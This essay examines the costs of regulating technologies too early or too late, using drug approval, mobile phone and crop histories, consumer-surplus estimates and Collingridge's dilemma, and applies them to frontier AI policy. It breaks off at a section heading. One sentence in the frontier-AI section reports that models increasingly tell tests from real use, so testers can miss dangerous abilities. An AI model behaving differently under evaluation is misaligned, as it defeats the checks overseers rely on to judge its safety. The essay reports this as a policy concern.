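# The Costs of Regulating Too Early or Too Late: Evidence from Drugs, Crops and the Internet, and Its Bearing on AI

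## Two ways to get the timing of regulation wrong

Governments usually have to decide how to regulate a new technology before anyone knows how much protection people need. They can err by holding back a medicine, seed or communications network that would have done more good than harm, or by allowing one that does more harm than good. By the time the harm becomes clear, the product may have millions of users and an industry behind it. Economists and physicians have spent about half a century measuring the losses from both kinds of error, mostly outside computing. Legislatures are now debating the same problem for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering scientific questions, whereas older systems handled one.

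Any decision to restrict or allow a technology ends in one of four ways:

| | Benefits exceed harms | Harms exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted** | Mistaken restriction | Correct decision |
| **Allowed** | Correct decision | Mistaken permission |

A mistaken restriction blocks, delays or burdens a technology whose benefits exceed its harms. In one small example, US authorities acted against the sweetener saccharin because they suspected that it caused cancer. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* lists saccharin among the cases where later evidence removed the suspicion. A mistaken permission allows a technology, or one use of it, whose harms exceed its benefits. The standard example is the sedative thalidomide. According to *Deadly Overcaution*, in which the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacks slow drug approval, companies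 sold thalidomide in over 40 countries before its link to severe birth defects became known.

The columns describe how things turned out, which nobody knows at the time of the decision, so an official can weigh the evidence properly and still make a choice that turns out to be wrong.

### Why the usual labels mislead

Statisticians call these errors type I and type II, but which error gets which name varies by field. In a drug trial, the analyst starts by assuming that the drug does nothing. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that must approve a medicine before sale, defines a type I error as rejecting that assumption when it is true, and so concluding that a useless drug works. Trials conventionally limit the chance of this error to about 2.5 per cent. A regulator who acts on such a false finding commits a mistaken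 permission.

Environmental scientists start from the assumption that an activity is harmless, so for them a "positive" is a finding of harm. Hansen and Tickner use "regulatory false positive" for a mistaken restriction, in which authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose it. They count the US swine flu campaign of 1976 as a false positive because it responded to a danger that proved unreal. Henry Miller, a physician who later worked at the FDA, also classes the episode as a false positive, but for a different reason. He calls the approval of the swine flu vaccine a "classic type 1 error" because the vaccine temporarily paralysed a small number of patients, a remark quoted in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency. Writers on drug regulation also disagree with one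 another about the term. The columnist Walter Williams (2018) uses "type I" for the rejection or delay of a good drug, the reverse of Miller's usage.

The labels swap because the starting assumption changes, and that assumption also separates two broad styles of regulation. Precautionary regulation restricts a product until its developer shows that it is acceptably safe, whereas permissive regulation lets anyone release a product until someone shows that it does harm. Premarket approval, in which a product must pass required tests and be authorised by a regulator before sale, is precautionary, but what happens when the regulator doesn't act can vary. Under a 1938 US law, a new-drug application went through automatically unless the FDA denied it. Since 1962, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute points out, an application has gone through only if the agency finds that the drug is safe and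 that it works.

Moving the burden of proof changes who is harmed by gaps in the evidence. Given the same evidence, a regulator who demands more proof will allow fewer bad products but delay more good ones. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

### When a rule arrives and how much it demands

People who complain that a government is regulating too early often mean that it is regulating too much. Timing is when a rule takes effect, relative to the spread of a technology and to the evidence about its harms. Stringency is how much the rule demands or forbids, and it can vary separately from timing.

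California's SB 53 is an early and fairly light rule. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a state law on frontier models passed while the federal government was promising to remove AI rules. Evidence on many of the risks is still thin. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but nobody needs a licence to release a model. The US drug amendments of 1962 were late and strict. Congress passed them after thalidomide had harmed people abroad. They required proof of effectiveness as well as safety and gave the FDA control over human trials.

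Whether a law is early or late depends on the product in question. The 1962 law was late for thalidomide but early for every medicine since, because each new drug must now meet the rule before its first sale. Economists who estimate the law's costs are therefore mainly measuring the effects of how strict a standing rule is. Their results bear only indirectly on whether a legislature should write its first rule for a technology this year or in five years.

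### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic account of why timing would be hard even for a competent and honest regulator. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that societies can steer a technology most easily when they know least about it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Eguiluz and colleagues). He called this the "dilemma of control".

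*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become known. A young technology is still easy to change, but its effects appear only as people turn it into products, deploy them widely and arrange their work around them. That process also gives the firms that have invested and the users who have adapted an interest in keeping things as they are, a problem usually called entrenchment. The article also discusses a related trap that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters described in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear, and political pressure pushes officials to resolve the doubt in favour of more fishing. This trap arises more because people with money at stake get to interpret the uncertainty than because knowledge comes late.

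Regulators have brought harmful technologies under control after they spread, which the dilemma, taken literally, implies is impossible. Millions of dirty cars were on the roads before regulators made manufacturers clean them up. This worked because chemists already understood the pollutants, even if the engines were new, and because the air recovered. Nuclear power is a more awkward case for Collingridge because he considered it the strongest example of his dilemma. The United States has had one large-scale commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the law-review article puts its projected deaths at zero.

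However, a safety record covers only one of the two errors. The same article gives an estimate of 13,200 deaths from US coal-fired electricity in 2010. If excessive caution kept reactors from replacing some of those coal plants, mistaken restriction caused some of those deaths, and a record of reactor accidents would not include them.

Regulators have struggled more, on the article's account, where the way a technology does harm is newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, and where the capability itself is diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI has a fair claim to all of those difficulties. Collingridge did not think such cases hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite his dilemma constantly and seldom engage with the rest of his work, which includes several ways round it. One is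 to keep a range of technical options open, so that no society comes to depend on a single choice. (Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known its option value.)

### Why one error is easier to see

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that drug officials will lean towards delay, using a pair of cases like the following. If a child dies from the side effects of a new drug, reporters can name the child and interview the parents. If a child dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured, the parents grieve just as much, but they probably never learn that the drug existed. The economist Milton Friedman made the same point in remarks that Econlib reprinted. He said that an official who turns down a drug that might have saved millions suffers no consequences, while one who approves another thalidomide loses their job.

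Some insiders agree. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, said that he was "unable to find a single instance" in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Miller recalled that in the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approving genetically engineered human insulin after four months, although the average review then took more than two and a half years. His supervisor accepted the data but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

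Most of this testimony reaches the public through people who want the agency to have less power, and one supervisor's remark is weak evidence by itself. But Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studied the FDA's approval times, reached a similar view of its motives. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he attributes the long reviews to the agency's concern for its reputation and its wish to avoid "visible mistakes". He also noticed that the FDA took longer over asthma medicines than over arthritis medicines, which he attributed to politics, because people with arthritis tend to be older, richer and more politically active. So the victims of delay can become visible if they organise. AIDS activists did this in October 1988 by demonstrating at FDA headquarters, and the agency eased access to experimental drugs in response to the crisis.

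The critics also argue that mistaken approvals correct themselves, because a bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and withdrawal, while a good drug that never arrives prompts no similar response. That seems right for a poison that acts quickly and is easy to trace, but it is much less convincing for pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the typical environmental case as nearly the opposite, with concrete, immediate benefits for identifiable people and delayed harms spread thinly over everyone. Someone whose lungs fail after decades of traffic fumes is as hard to identify as a patient who missed out on a drug. Which error stays hidden depends on how quickly the harm appears and how easily people can trace it to its source.

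Critics can therefore accuse the FDA of opposite failures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes one camp, mostly on the political right, that believes delay has caused tens of thousands of invisible deaths, and another, mostly on the left, that believes lax approval has caused tens of thousands of visible ones. Settling the dispute requires estimating what would have happened under a different rule.

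### Frontier AI and the "evidence dilemma"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an AI version of this dilemma, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

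This is close to Collingridge's argument, but where he worried that the technology would become entrenched, Bengio and colleagues also worry that a bad rule will. They mention AI's benefits elsewhere, but neither of their two statements of the dilemma lists losing those benefits as a drawback of acting early, although "harmful" interventions could include it. In the debate over drugs, that loss is the main objection to early restriction, and leaving it out makes early action look less harmful than it may be.

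Waiting may also teach regulators less about AI than it did about earlier technologies. Bengio and colleagues report solid evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but the evidence on risks that future capabilities may bring depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release. Some mistakes also cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numerical values produced by training and needed to run the model) once a developer publishes them.

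Because AI has such a short record, people on every side argue from older technologies. Eguiluz and colleagues cite thalidomide and aviation in favour of early AI rules. They write that in 1959, passengers in the United States and Canada faced a fatal crash on about 1 in 25,000 departures, and that the odds in the United States and the European Union have since fallen to about 1 in 29 million. They credit regulation, but aircraft, engines and navigation also improved over those decades, and the figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the engineering. Opponents of early regulation use the same drug history to show the harm caution can do.

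Governments regulated the same kinds of medicines, genetically modified crops and internet services differently, so researchers could compare the results. British patients could get some medicines years before American patients could. Farmers in some countries planted modified seeds that other governments kept out. The United States left internet companies largely alone in areas where Europe later wrote detailed rules. Countries also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't fully isolate the effects of regulation, but they let economists estimate what people lost because of a restriction.

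## How economists put a number on delay

There are no sales data for a product while the law keeps it off the market. To estimate what people lost, an economist usually waits until the product goes on sale, works out from buyers' behaviour how much they gain from it, and then estimates what they would have gained under a different rule. This imagined alternative is called the counterfactual. Sales data help economists estimate the gains but not the counterfactual, which is the source of much of the disagreement over the cost of delay.

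### The virtual price

Someone who would have paid $120 a month for a mobile phone and gets one for $50 is $70 a month better off. Economists call this difference consumer surplus and add it up over all buyers. If a government keeps the phone off the market, the buyer loses that $70 a month but still has the $50.

To add up the surplus, economists need to know the price at which demand would fall to zero. In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed treating a missing product as if it were on sale at that price. The name "virtual price" comes from a paper on rationing that Erwin Rothbarth published soon afterwards, as Diewert and Feenstra recount in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (2022). Rationing is relevant here because a ban is equivalent to a ration of zero.

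Sellers rarely charge so much that every customer leaves, so economists have to infer the virtual price. *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index* (Hausman 2003) gives a shortcut that needs only the current price (*p*), the quantity sold (*q*) and the price elasticity of demand (*e*). The elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent, written here as a positive number.

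1. Near the current price, each 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by *e* per cent.
2. Suppose that demand is a straight line, so that each further rise of the same size removes the same number of sales. Sales reach zero when the price has risen by *p/e*, which makes the virtual price *p + p/e*.
3. The keenest buyer gains *p/e* and the most reluctant gains nothing, so the average gain is half of *p/e*.
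4. Multiplying the average gain by the quantity sold gives a total surplus of *pq/2e*.

Since buyers spend *pq* a year, yearly consumer surplus equals yearly spending divided by twice the elasticity. If people spend $10 billion a year on a service with an elasticity of 0.5, the surplus is $10 billion a year. With an elasticity of 2, it would be $2.5 billion, because buyers who readily leave when the price rises must have decent alternatives.

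The straight line gives a low estimate as long as the true demand curve bends outwards, with a few enthusiasts willing to pay very high prices. Economists often assume instead that the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price. If it is above 1, the surplus is spending divided by (*e* − 1), which Diewert and Feenstra show is always more than double the straight-line figure. If it is 1 or below, the surplus is infinite. The choice of model can matter even more in practice. When Diewert and Feenstra fitted two respectable models of demand to the same frozen-juice sales from one grocery store, the estimated gains from new varieties differed about sixfold.

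### Voice mail and mobile phones

The best-known application is *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman 1997), which studies two services that reached Americans late. One was voice mail run from the telephone company's exchange. In 1981 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, for permission to offer it as part of its ordinary service. The FCC refused, fearing that AT&T would subsidise the new service from its local telephone monopoly, and the court settlement that broke up AT&T then barred the local companies from offering it. They introduced it in 1990. Hausman puts the delay at about ten years in his introduction, counting from AT&T's first proposals in the late 1970s, but at five to seven years in the body of the paper.

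Hausman estimated demand from prices and subscriptions in 18 states between 1991 and 1994. A company may charge more where demand is strong, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. He therefore used prices in other states, which partly reflect the shared cost of equipment, to isolate price differences that local demand had not caused. He estimated an elasticity of 1.61 and a consumer gain of $1.27 billion a year by 1994. Assuming a straight-line demand curve gives a gain of about $480 million a year. This is annual spending of roughly $1.5 billion, from 16 million subscribers paying about $8 a month, divided by twice the elasticity.

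Mobile phones were a far bigger market, with subscribers spending about $24 billion a year. Hausman used a confidential survey of operators in the thirty largest US metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993 and found that demand had a price elasticity of 0.51. A straight-line demand curve with that elasticity gives a consumer surplus of $24.2 billion a year. His preferred curve gives an infinite surplus when elasticity is that low, so he counted only the gains from the fall in prices since 1985 and got $49.8 billion a year. The standard error was $22.6 billion, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly $6 billion to $94 billion.

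Hausman's lower bound should stay at about $24 billion. He tried to raise it to $31 billion because he put the straight-line virtual price at $97.09 a month and called that too low, since some customers already paid $125. But $97.09 is the difference between the average bill of $48.84 and the virtual price, which is really about $146 and already above $125.

Hausman measured the cost of the delay as what Americans lost in 1983, the year mobile phone service began, assuming it could have begun ten years earlier.

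| Assumed market in 1983 | Loss in that year (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and use as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 per cent higher, with fewer users as a result | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 per cent higher and demand half the 1994 level | $16.7 billion |

These are losses for one year, but the figure people usually quote is a total. In *New Products and Price Indices*, a later summary of his research, Hausman put the cost of the delay at "closer to $100 billion". The introduction to the 1997 paper uses the same phrase, adds "in total", and says that more than $25 billion was lost in a single year. Neither source shows how he reached the total, which years it covers or whether he discounted the losses. Four years at $25 billion would produce it. Ten years at even the lowest figure in the table would come to $167 billion, but annual losses would have started lower, because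 a service launched in 1973 would have had few users at first.

The total is plausible as an order of magnitude. Hausman cites an earlier estimate by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley of about $85 billion for a ten-year delay. But later work, such as Gruber and Verboven's *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (2001), has cited the total as if it were a measurement. The yearly figures have much better support.

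### Would an earlier phone have been worth as much?

The journal printed comments by two economists, Ariel Pakes and Gregory Rosston. Pakes was sceptical of the statistics because surplus depends on what people would do at prices nobody has ever charged, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Hausman had also modelled each service alone, although voice mail competed with answering machines, and mobile phones with car phones and ordinary lines. Pakes even doubted that economists had shown that demand bends outwards, since the models they normally fit assume it.

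He still believed the lower bounds, because he found it hard to imagine that the business user who most valued a mobile phone would not pay $100 a month for it. He thought Hausman had been too cautious about voice mail, because answering machines were worse in the 1980s and an alternative would have been worth more.

Rosston, then deputy chief economist at the FCC, criticised Hausman's counterfactual. (Hausman had ties too, having testified for the local telephone companies in a dispute over FCC pricing rules.) A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 by 1991, so Rosston thought that a price only 50 per cent higher might be far too low for an earlier launch. His objection is stronger than he suggested, because $2,600 spread over three years, as Hausman spread handset costs in his regression, comes to about $72 a month, more than the average bill for the service itself. On the straight-line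 demand curve, a cost increase of that size would drive away more than half the users and remove over four-fifths of the surplus. Both losses would be smaller if the demand curve bent outwards.

The early product was also worse. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a history of the US delay, dates the first hand-held cellular phone to 1982, and according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025), most US cellular phones were car phones until the mid-1990s. Consistent with this, Hausman's regression found that cities with commutes 10 per cent longer had about 10 per cent more subscribers. Americans in the 1970s therefore mostly missed out on an expensive car phone. Some of them wanted one badly, though. Davis reports that New Yorkers could wait years for the older mobile service, which had very few channels, and that early cellular sales beat forecasts despite the price of the equipment.

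Rosston added that the delay may have prevented a monopoly. In 1974 and 1975 the FCC planned to license one operator in each area, but by 1982 it had settled on two competing ones. With two operators, however, each received less radio spectrum. AT&T, which had wanted a single system, estimated that the smaller allocations raised the cost per user, excluding the car unit, from about $650 to about $1,600.

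Hausman studied mobile phones and voice mail, which he called great success stories. Neither discussant dwelt on how he chose these cases. His paper also mentions Picturephone, a video-calling service that flopped, and a long delay to it would have cost consumers very little. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise valued a year's delay for three drug classes that it had picked as successes. Studies of successes show how much a delay can cost, but they can't show what the average delay costs.

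### Counting life-years instead of sales

Consumer surplus is an awkward measure for medicines. Insurers or governments often pay the bill, so sales are a poor measure of what a drug is worth to the patient, and a poor patient may be unable to pay much for a drug that would save their life. Health researchers therefore often count life-years. A life-year is one year of one person's life. Researchers estimate how many patients would have taken the drug during the delay and multiply by the extra time each would have lived. If 10,000 patients a year would each have gained six months, a two-year delay loses 10,000 life-years. Researchers have used this unit for slow drug approvals and for Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A.

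To compare life-years with money, analysts usually start from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and this sum is the "value of a statistical life". It isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) now uses a central figure of $14.1 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

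Analysts can then divide this value by the number of years a typical person has left. If that is forty years, $14.1 million comes to about $350,000 per life-year. If they discount future years at 3 per cent, the forty years count as 23, and the value of each rises to about $610,000. At that rate, the imaginary two-year drug delay costs $6.1 billion. These figures are illustrations, not the department's published values. A refinement, the quality-adjusted life-year, counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) notes that analysts sometimes apply one constant value to all quality-adjusted life-years when they put a price on illness.

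Measuring delay in life-years avoids having to guess a virtual price, but researchers must still decide who would have received the drug and whether it would have worked as well in ordinary patients as in the trial.

### Four choices that move the total

**The counterfactual date.** Hausman assumed that US mobile service could have begun in the early 1970s. Judging by Davis's history, that is about the earliest feasible date. AT&T sent the FCC its technical description in December 1971 and later promised service within two years of a permit. Japan launched the first network in 1979, according to PolicyTracker's *50 years of mobile phone calls*. Measured against Japan, the United States was only about four years late. At the other extreme, Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* counts the delay from 1945, when the head of the FCC described "handie-talkies" to magazine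 readers. Neither the transistor nor the microprocessors that AT&T's system relied on had been invented by then.

**The speed of adoption.** The United States had one million cellular subscribers in 1987, four years after launch, and 42 million by the end of 1996. An analyst who assumes mass use from the first day will greatly overstate the early loss from delay. But the loss can continue after the product arrives, because a country that starts late may stay behind. Gruber and Verboven tracked mobile phones in 140 countries and found that late starters grew faster but caught up slowly. In the version of their model that allowed for lasting differences between countries, the effects of late licensing persisted until about 2002. Simpler versions put convergence in 2014 or 2019.

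**The discount rate.** A loss of $10 billion a year for ten years adds up to $100 billion if every year counts equally. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the same loss is worth about $70 billion when valued at the start of the delay and $138 billion when valued at the end. Discounting matters most when benefits and harms arrive many years apart. A harm thirty years away keeps 41 per cent of its value at a 3 per cent rate but only 13 per cent at 7 per cent, so a high rate favours products whose benefits come before their harms.

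Hausman's headline figures count only consumers' gains. They leave out companies' profits, which would raise the cost of delay, and any harm that the restriction prevented. He separately estimated that the subsidies the FCC feared from voice mail would have cost the economy less than $100,000, compared with a gain of more than $1 billion. Rosston replied that this kind of calculation ignores transfers, because local customers could pay the telephone company much more without the economy as a whole losing much. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) attempted a fuller account for medicines by comparing the gains from faster approval with the life-years lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

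Governments can leave out harms as well. In January 2026 the EPA announced looser air-pollution rules and said it would stop putting a money value on some of the health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that this amounts to valuing them at zero, which is a less plausible estimate than the uncertain ones it replaced.

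## What stricter drug approval delayed or prevented

American law had required a safety review of every new medicine since 1938, and thalidomide never passed it. The birth defects it caused abroad still led Congress to adopt the 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments, although their main new requirement was proof that drugs worked, rather than proof that they were safe. Companies also had to submit animal results and a testing plan before giving a new drug to any person, and they could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected within sixty days. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reports that the average review took seven months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967.

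Stricter approval rules can delay patients' access to a drug by a few years, or prevent it altogether if no company thinks the drug worth developing. Researchers can measure a delay by looking at a country where the drug is already on sale, but they cannot count the drugs that no company developed.

### Drugs that arrived late

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the new medicines available to American and British doctors after 1962. He found that useful drugs often reached Britain first, and his work made "drug lag" a standard term for the delay between a medicine's arrival in one country and its arrival in another. The lag was much longer for heart and circulation drugs than for antibiotics. Grabowski and colleagues point out that we would expect this pattern if the effectiveness rule caused the delay, because an antibiotic is presumably much easier to prove effective.

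American companies also changed their behavior. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) traced new drugs discovered in American laboratories that went on sale in Britain.

| When the drug reached the US market | Launched in Britain 1960–62 | Launched in Britain 1972–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Before Britain | 38 | 8 |
| Same year | 13 | 2 |
| After Britain | 5 | 6 |
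| Not on sale in the US | 1 | 12 |

By the early 1970s, Americans were getting most of these drugs later than the British or not at all. The twelve drugs missing from the United States probably include some that were still waiting for approval and some that companies had given up on there. A few may have been useless or dangerous, so their absence may not have been a loss.

Testing also moved abroad. Before 1966, fifteen large American companies tested virtually all their new compounds at home first, but by 1974 they tested about half of them abroad first. The American lag in approvals later reversed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from a business lobby, puts the share of new medicines first approved outside the United States at 70 per cent in 1992 and about 30 per cent now, and attributes the drop to the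 fees that companies began paying for faster reviews.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many drugs the law had kept off the market by predicting how many launches there would have been without it. He assumed that launches depend on the size of the market, which he measured by prescriptions filled outside hospitals and by spending on doctors. He worked out how launches had responded to both measures between 1948 and 1962, then projected the same relationship forward. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody has sold before.

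The United States gained an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model predicted about 41 a year for the later period without the 1962 amendments, and he attributed the whole gap to them. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) recounts that launches also fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain.

The loss of 25 drugs a year harmed patients only if some of those drugs worked, and Congress had meant the law to keep out drugs that didn't. Peltzman therefore weighed the consumer surplus lost with the missing drugs against the money patients saved by not buying ineffective ones. He reasoned that ineffective drugs lose sales as doctors gain experience with them, so if the FDA was now screening them out, new drugs should have held their sales better after 1962 than before. He found no such improvement. Ratings by hospitals, state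 welfare panels and the American Medical Association also suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective in either period. On those ratings, perfect screening would have removed about four drugs a year.

He concluded that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their drug purchases would have. Sales figures in Grabowski and colleagues imply a market of about $4.4 billion in 1971, so the equivalent loss that year would have been $220 million to $440 million. This is a loss of consumer surplus, which is a flawed measure of what medicines are worth.

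### Late or never?

Launches fall temporarily when drugs take longer to reach the market, even if companies abandon none, but Peltzman treated the missing drugs as lost. Grabowski and colleagues put the average time from research spending to launch at four years in 1962 and seven in 1967. Drugs launched in 1962 therefore came from research done around 1958, and those launched in 1967 from research done around 1960, so five years of launches drew on only two years of research. That alone would have cut the launch rate by 60 per cent, which is the entire effect Peltzman estimated.

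But launches should recover once the lag stops growing. By the same rough estimates, it levelled off at eight years in 1970, yet American companies launched fewer drugs per research dollar in 1970–74 than in the late 1960s. When Grabowski and colleagues allowed for the growing lag in their model, their estimate of regulation's effect shrank only slightly. Delay probably explains much of the sudden drop in launches after 1962, but it can't explain why the drop lasted.

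### Other suspects

Peltzman's model included only demand, so anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962 counted as an effect of the law. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's head in the mid-1970s, thought chemists had already made the easier discoveries, and noted that drug launches were also falling in Britain, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide alone had scared doctors and companies away from new drugs, and would have done so even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Safety science had also advanced, and companies might have run the expensive new tests even if the law hadn't required them.

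The timing partly supports Peltzman. Launches of new drugs rose slightly through the 1950s, then fell from 44 a year in 1959–62 to 17 in 1963–66. But Grabowski and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per research dollar was already falling by about 10 per cent a year between 1954 and 1960, a decline that companies had offset by spending more.

Schmidt also maintained that the number of important drugs had held steady and that only minor ones had declined. Peltzman's own counts give this slight support, because new combinations and copies of existing drugs fell by 68 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for new chemical entities. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of new chemical entities fell by two-thirds, but their sales over the first three years fell by only 40 per cent, so the average new drug was selling better. But the whole market had more than doubled, and the new drugs'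 share of it fell from 20 to 5.5 per cent. Most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline. Even if the law mainly blocked trivial products, it also blocked a fair number of others.

Another criticism is that Peltzman left out trust. In testimony to the US Senate, Ramachandran (2025) says the testing standards that followed the 1962 law reassure patients and clinicians. If doctors prescribe a new drug sooner because they trust the trials behind it, the law has made every approved drug more valuable. No one has convincingly measured this benefit. Peltzman's sales data show no sign of it, but they cover only the first few years after the law, and a reputation for reliable testing may take decades to build.

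### Britain as a control

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from other possible causes by looking at Britain. Dwindling research opportunities, fear after thalidomide and better safety science should all have affected British companies too, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Its main change in the 1960s was a safety review, introduced in 1963, similar to the one the United States had had since 1938.

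For each country, the three economists divided the number of new drugs discovered and launched at home by research spending about five years earlier. Inverting their figures gives the research cost of each drug, in millions of 1963 dollars:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

These figures overstate the cost of a new drug, because companies spent perhaps half of the money on other products, but the trends are useful. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost rose sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain, so factors specific to the United States roughly doubled the cost there. In their regressions, Grabowski and colleagues assumed that American research productivity would otherwise have fallen at the British rate after 1960, and looked for an additional drop when the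 law changed. They estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

They attribute "more than one-third" of the total increase to regulation, but the effects multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase between them. On a proportional scale, regulation accounts for between a third and just under a half. In dollars, dividing the late-1960s American cost by even 1.8 would remove more than half of the increase.

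The economists meant their estimate to be low, so they attributed the entire British decline before 1971 to causes other than regulation, although British companies faced some new rules at home and also sold drugs in America. But they had only two years of British figures from before 1962, and the result is sensitive to when the comparison ends. By 1970–74, the cost had risen eightfold in the United States and nearly sevenfold in Britain, so the American increase was only about 1.2 times the British one. Grabowski and colleagues suspect that Britain's stricter law of 1971 caused the late jump there. If they are right, the jump is further evidence that such rules are expensive. A sceptic could reply that British laboratories ran short of good ideas a few years later than American ones.

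On balance, the evidence supports a large effect of regulation but not Peltzman's claim that it caused the whole decline. His estimate of regulation's cost, expressed as a tax, should therefore be lower.

The higher cost also changed who developed drugs. The number of companies launching at least one new chemical entity fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71, according to Grabowski and Vernon. The four largest companies doubled their share of new-drug sales to 49 per cent, while their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26 per cent. Large multinationals could spread the cost of trials over many products and start selling abroad while they waited for FDA approval.

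### Generic drugs and pandemic vaccines

Peltzman's hardest problem was judging whether the missing drugs would have worked. This problem doesn't arise with generic drugs, because doctors already have years of experience with the originals. Generic drug makers still need FDA approval, and by 2015 the median wait had reached 42 months. In 2017 the agency began giving priority to drugs with few competitors, and generic approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month over the next two years.

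Mulligan modelled the value of easier entry, taking into account lower prices, the cost of applications and the smaller reward for inventing a drug. In his model, the first generic competitor does slightly more harm than good, because it takes a large part of the inventor's profit and the cost of its application uses up most of the gain from lower prices. The second and third competitors bring a clear net benefit. Mulligan puts the gain from easier entry between 2012 and 2020 at about 1 per cent of a drug's revenue before its patent expires. He calls this the same order of magnitude as Peltzman's loss, although he puts that loss at about 8 per cent of revenue. He assumes that patents already last the ideal length of time and that lower entry costs explain every change in the number of manufacturers.

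His other case is a hypothetical six-month delay to covid-19 vaccines in the United States. Covid was killing about 500,000 Americans a year, so a vaccine that prevented 90 per cent of deaths would save 225,000 lives in six months. Mulligan valued each life at $2.1 million, because those who died tended to be old or already ill, and so estimated the cost of the delay at $0.47 trillion. At the $14.1 million that HHS now uses for an average life, the cost would be about $3.2 trillion. His second method, which also counts the work, schooling and ordinary activity that people gave up to avoid infection, gives a cost of between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, depending on how much a vaccine would have revived the economy and reduced deaths.

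These sums are the value of six months, and they don't measure any delay that the FDA caused. Moderna made its first trial batch by 7 February 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The trials that showed how well it worked took up much of that time, and the calculation assumes their result. Mulligan argues more convincingly that the cost of delay includes rare but enormous losses. No pandemic as dangerous as covid struck during the years that Peltzman studied.

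### A $10 trillion year

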